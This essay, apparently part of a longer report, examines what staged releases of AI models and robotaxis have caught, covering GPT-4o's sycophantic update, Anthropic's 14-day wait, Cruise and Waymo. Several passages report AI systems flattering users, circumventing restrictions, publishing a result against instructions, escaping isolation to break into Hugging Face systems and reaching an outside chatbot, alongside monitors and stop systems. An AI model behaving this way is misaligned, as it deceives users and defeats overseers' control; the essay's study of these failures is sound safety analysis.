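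The campaign group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on real-world testing. The missing point gives this objection some support. But Article 60 didn't cover these products before, so the change didn't take away anyone's existing right to reversal.

Article 60 can also conflict with the usual ways of undoing a system's actions. A participant who withdraws may demand "immediate and permanent deletion" of their personal data, and a soft deletion that keeps a hidden copy for 30 days would not meet that demand. Snapshots are a bigger problem, because restoring one taken before the deletion would bring the data back. A provider therefore has to be able to erase one participant's data from its logs and backups and still reverse the system's decisions about everyone else.

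## What have staged releases caught in practice, and what got through?

Staged releases have caught serious faults while few people were exposed, mainly when somebody was watching what the system did, but faults have got through when the operators were measuring something else. The public evidence comes from a handful of cases at AI developers and robotaxi companies. Each can be treated as a test with a release stage, a level of exposure, a signal and a time to react.

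### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem got through.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on stored test questions, checked it for serious safety risks and had experienced staff talk to it. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired replies and how much they used the model. The stored questions and the A/B test both gave good results. Some of the staff thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

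| April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 | The update reached all users |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

So OpenAI took about two days after full release to detect the fault and another day or two to reverse it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The change of instructions was a useful partial fix because it took effect before the full rollback started.

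A bigger A/B test would not have helped much. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then judged the model partly by the same ratings. A model trained on these ratings will usually score well on them. OpenAI thinks the new signal favoured agreeable replies and helped to weaken the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

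OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have done harm together. A factorial test can detect such a combination, but only if it measures the harm. OpenAI tested the combined model. However, none of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were already working on related problems.

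A slower rollout would certainly have exposed fewer people, but whether it would have caught the fault depends on what OpenAI reviewed. A rollout to 1% of 500 million users would have reached five million people. If one in 10,000 of them had complained about flattery, OpenAI would have had 500 complaints, and someone reading them would have noticed the pattern. If the reviewer had looked only at average ratings, they would probably have raised the exposure to 5%.

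Replay seems the most likely of the earlier methods to have worked, because a grader could have counted flattering replies before any user saw one. But someone would first have had to set the grader to check for sycophancy, or run an open-ended audit like the ones OpenAI later added to its deployment simulations.

The staff testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI received before the release, and doubts about a model's manner did not block launches at the time. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such problems even when the A/B results look good. For some releases, it also planned an extra phase in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback. The promise will be hard to keep under commercial pressure. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes an OpenAI employee who boasted, days before the rollback, that the company had never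 shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly.

### A fault caught inside the company

A year later, OpenAI caught a different kind of fault in a much smaller release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave its own staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got round restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and once published a result outside the company against its instructions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

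OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to keep to its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

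This is the clearest public example of the sequence working as intended. A small group used the model under monitoring, and the company could withdraw access. There is less evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after these incidents and then tested them by replaying the same ones. That test doesn't show much about how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier actions in the replay, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly.

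OpenAI also does not give the number of sessions since access resumed. By the rule of three, 300 sessions without a serious failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 1%, while 30,000 would lower that limit to one in 10,000. OpenAI has also been adjusting the safeguards, which it made deliberately cautious at first, to interrupt less often.

Limited access did not make every effect reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result the model had published, but other people had already used it in their own work. This reuse did no obvious damage, though a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

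An earlier test might have found the fault if it had lasted as long as the real work. A model that keeps trying for an hour may get past an obstacle that would stop it in a ten-minute test.

### Three stages and a stop order

OpenAI now applies staged access to all its most advanced models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account.

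| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's training, automatic filters and later investigation |

The move from the first stage to the second is risky even though few people use the model. Staff can give it access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code, which is more than most customers would allow, so one bad action can do far more damage. OpenAI therefore tests the model before this move, partly by replaying records of its staff's coding work, and monitors all internal use of its frontier models.

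In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluation should have been the safest stage, since it is supposed to come before any live exposure. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible. It has since tightened its rules so that frontier training runs without an internet connection, and it uses its own strongest models to look for gaps in the isolation.

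The new arrangements had already failed once by the time OpenAI described them. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the isolation. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop that should have ended the training run then failed, and the run continued for roughly two and a half hours until staff shut it down. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

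In terms of the refund shop's loss formula, detection was quick but reversal was slow. OpenAI has tried to speed up reversal with a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down. It withdraws the permission each job needs to get output from the model, so the stop doesn't depend on the researcher's code. The delay arises because the computers store permissions briefly before checking them again, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it.

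If the new system had been in place and staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about 162. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job, so the new system doesn't shorten the time people spend hesitating over an alert.

A large team of agents can do a lot of work even in 35 seconds. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, and that many agents do about 97 hours of work between them in that time.

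Some critics doubt that off-switches can work for advanced models. Experts cited by Stan point out that large models run in data centres around the world, which are designed to keep running despite any single failure, and that the developer may not control all of them. This objection is serious for models already on sale, but it applies less to OpenAI's system, which covers research on the company's own infrastructure.

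A more basic weakness of the reviews is that OpenAI is judging its own models. An internal safety group checks some of the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI wants each large training run to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the company's efforts after the July breach looked genuine, but expected their strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

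### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that as an experiment the company would not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. The worry is that models that help build their successors could make AI advance faster than people can check it. Amodei also proposes a waiting period required by law, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

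Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more favourable but also wants a longer wait. The forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the effect of applying the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates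 come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait covers every small improvement. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique while the stakes are lower.

Both critics are mainly concerned with how much the wait slows AI down, but for testing it matters more what Anthropic can learn in that time. Fourteen days would have been more than enough to find a fault like GPT-4o's, which became obvious over a weekend once millions of people had the model. It would be short for a model whose tasks can last for weeks, because Anthropic might see only one or two complete sessions of each task.

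The commitment, as Häggström quotes it, sets a length of time but no test for the model to pass. The Next Web reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued earlier in the year that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard rather than observe a fixed delay. That would be better if anyone could reliably tell when a model met the standard, but Lifland considers the science of risk assessment too immature to avoid contested judgements. A fixed wait needs no such judgement, and an outsider with access to the company's records could check whether the company had kept to it. A developer could easily use both, with the fixed wait as a minimum and the standard as a condition for ending it.

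### Cruise and the permit ladder

For driverless cars, a public authority has controlled the stages of release. In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued three kinds of permit. A company could first test with a safety driver, then without one, and finally offer a service to the public. A second regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, decided whether the company could charge passengers.

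On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres.

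The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It let the company keep its permit to test with a safety driver, which in effect returned Cruise to the first stage. Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software.

Part of the delay concerned video evidence. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the car dragging the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Whichever account is right, a regulator that learns of a fault from the operator can't respond until the operator reports it.

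Halving the fleet in August was a reasonable response to an uncertain signal, but at best it halved the chance of a crash like this one. More miles with a few cars would probably not have exposed the fault either, because it appeared only after another driver's collision put a person under the car. Engineers could have looked for it by simulating what the car does after every kind of crash. The fault was in the car's fallback of pulling over after a collision, which is usually safe and which operators rely on when something else has already gone wrong.

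### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (a 95% reduction) and 357 fewer in which an airbag opened (82%). Waymo (2026) also estimates 841 fewer crashes with any injury, which Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) also gives as an 82% reduction.

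The approximate numbers of crashes follow from these figures. For example, 55 is 95% of 58, which leaves three.

| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 185 | about 1,025 | 82% |
| Airbag opened | about 78 | about 435 | 82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. If the human figure of 58 is right and chance is the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

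Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. Waymo has also driven almost exactly that far, but at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Such a death would count in Waymo's comparison, which includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

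An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is consistent with Waymo's figures. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Neither comparison randomly assigned journeys to Waymo or human drivers, so the two may differ in their routes, hours and weather. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the good result.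 Austin accounts for only 8% of Waymo's miles, so the average could easily hide a problem there.

Even so, differences like these probably can't explain the whole gap. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the IIHS study would have to overstate the human crash rate more than threefold, and Waymo's comparison of injury crashes would have to overstate it more than fivefold. Waymo's cars probably do crash less than human drivers on the roads they use.

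But a crash rate can't reveal faults that don't cause crashes. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, make this point about harm to passengers and bystanders in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026). Waymo's experience on freeways is another example. The company carried its own employees on freeways before it opened these rides to the public in November 2025, but in June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because the software could not recognise some construction zones and closed ramps (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed areas.

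The fault had either returned or persisted. In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the cars will stay off freeways until Waymo has a final remedy.

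Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so none of these 11 entries would have changed its crash figures. Its comparison with human crash rates also may not have covered freeways properly, because the version it published in March 2026 used rates for surface streets. The evidence of a problem came from individual incidents, which the DMV treated as serious before anyone was hurt.

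The DMV responded proportionately by banning Waymo's cars from freeways while leaving its service on ordinary streets alone. But the ban came five months after the first freeway recall, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes in the meantime. A stricter rule would have kept them off freeways after the June recall until they passed tests on replayed and staged road closures. This fault would have been far easier to test for than Cruise's, because construction zones are common enough for Waymo to collect hundreds of recordings with a safety driver at the wheel.

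### How much can a few cases prove?

The GPT-4o case shows that an update can get good ratings in an A/B test and still be harmful. This conclusion needs no comparison group, because a single case can disprove a general claim.

A few cases aren't enough to estimate how often staged releases work. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025. If the April update was one of the five and the only one that needed a rollback, the observed failure rate is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

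The published cases are also a biased sample. Suppose two developers each prepare ten faulty updates. The first quietly catches nine in small trials, and the tenth becomes a scandal. The second catches one, publishes an article about it, and never notices the other nine. Someone who followed only the news would trust the second developer more, even though the first caught far more of its faults.

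At OpenAI, any employee can nominate an incident for publication, but an internal safety group settles disagreements. The outside assessors who began work there in November may eventually give a fuller picture, if they can publish their findings. Outside scrutiny is already easier in driving, where Waymo must report its crashes to federal authorities, which helps outsiders such as the IIHS calculate a crash rate independently.

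None of these cases shows what would have happened under a different release schedule. To find out, a developer could randomly assign each update to a fast or a slow rollout and compare how many in each group caused serious harm. If a slow rollout cut the share of harmful releases from 20% to 10%, the developer would need about 200 updates on each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five major updates a year, the test would take nearly 80 years.

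Developers could keep a small random comparison group on the old version after each update, as the refund shop could with its staff. This could show whether the new version was causing harm that builds up slowly, such as users' growing dependence on a chatbot. It would not show the best speed for a rollout, which would take much longer to learn.
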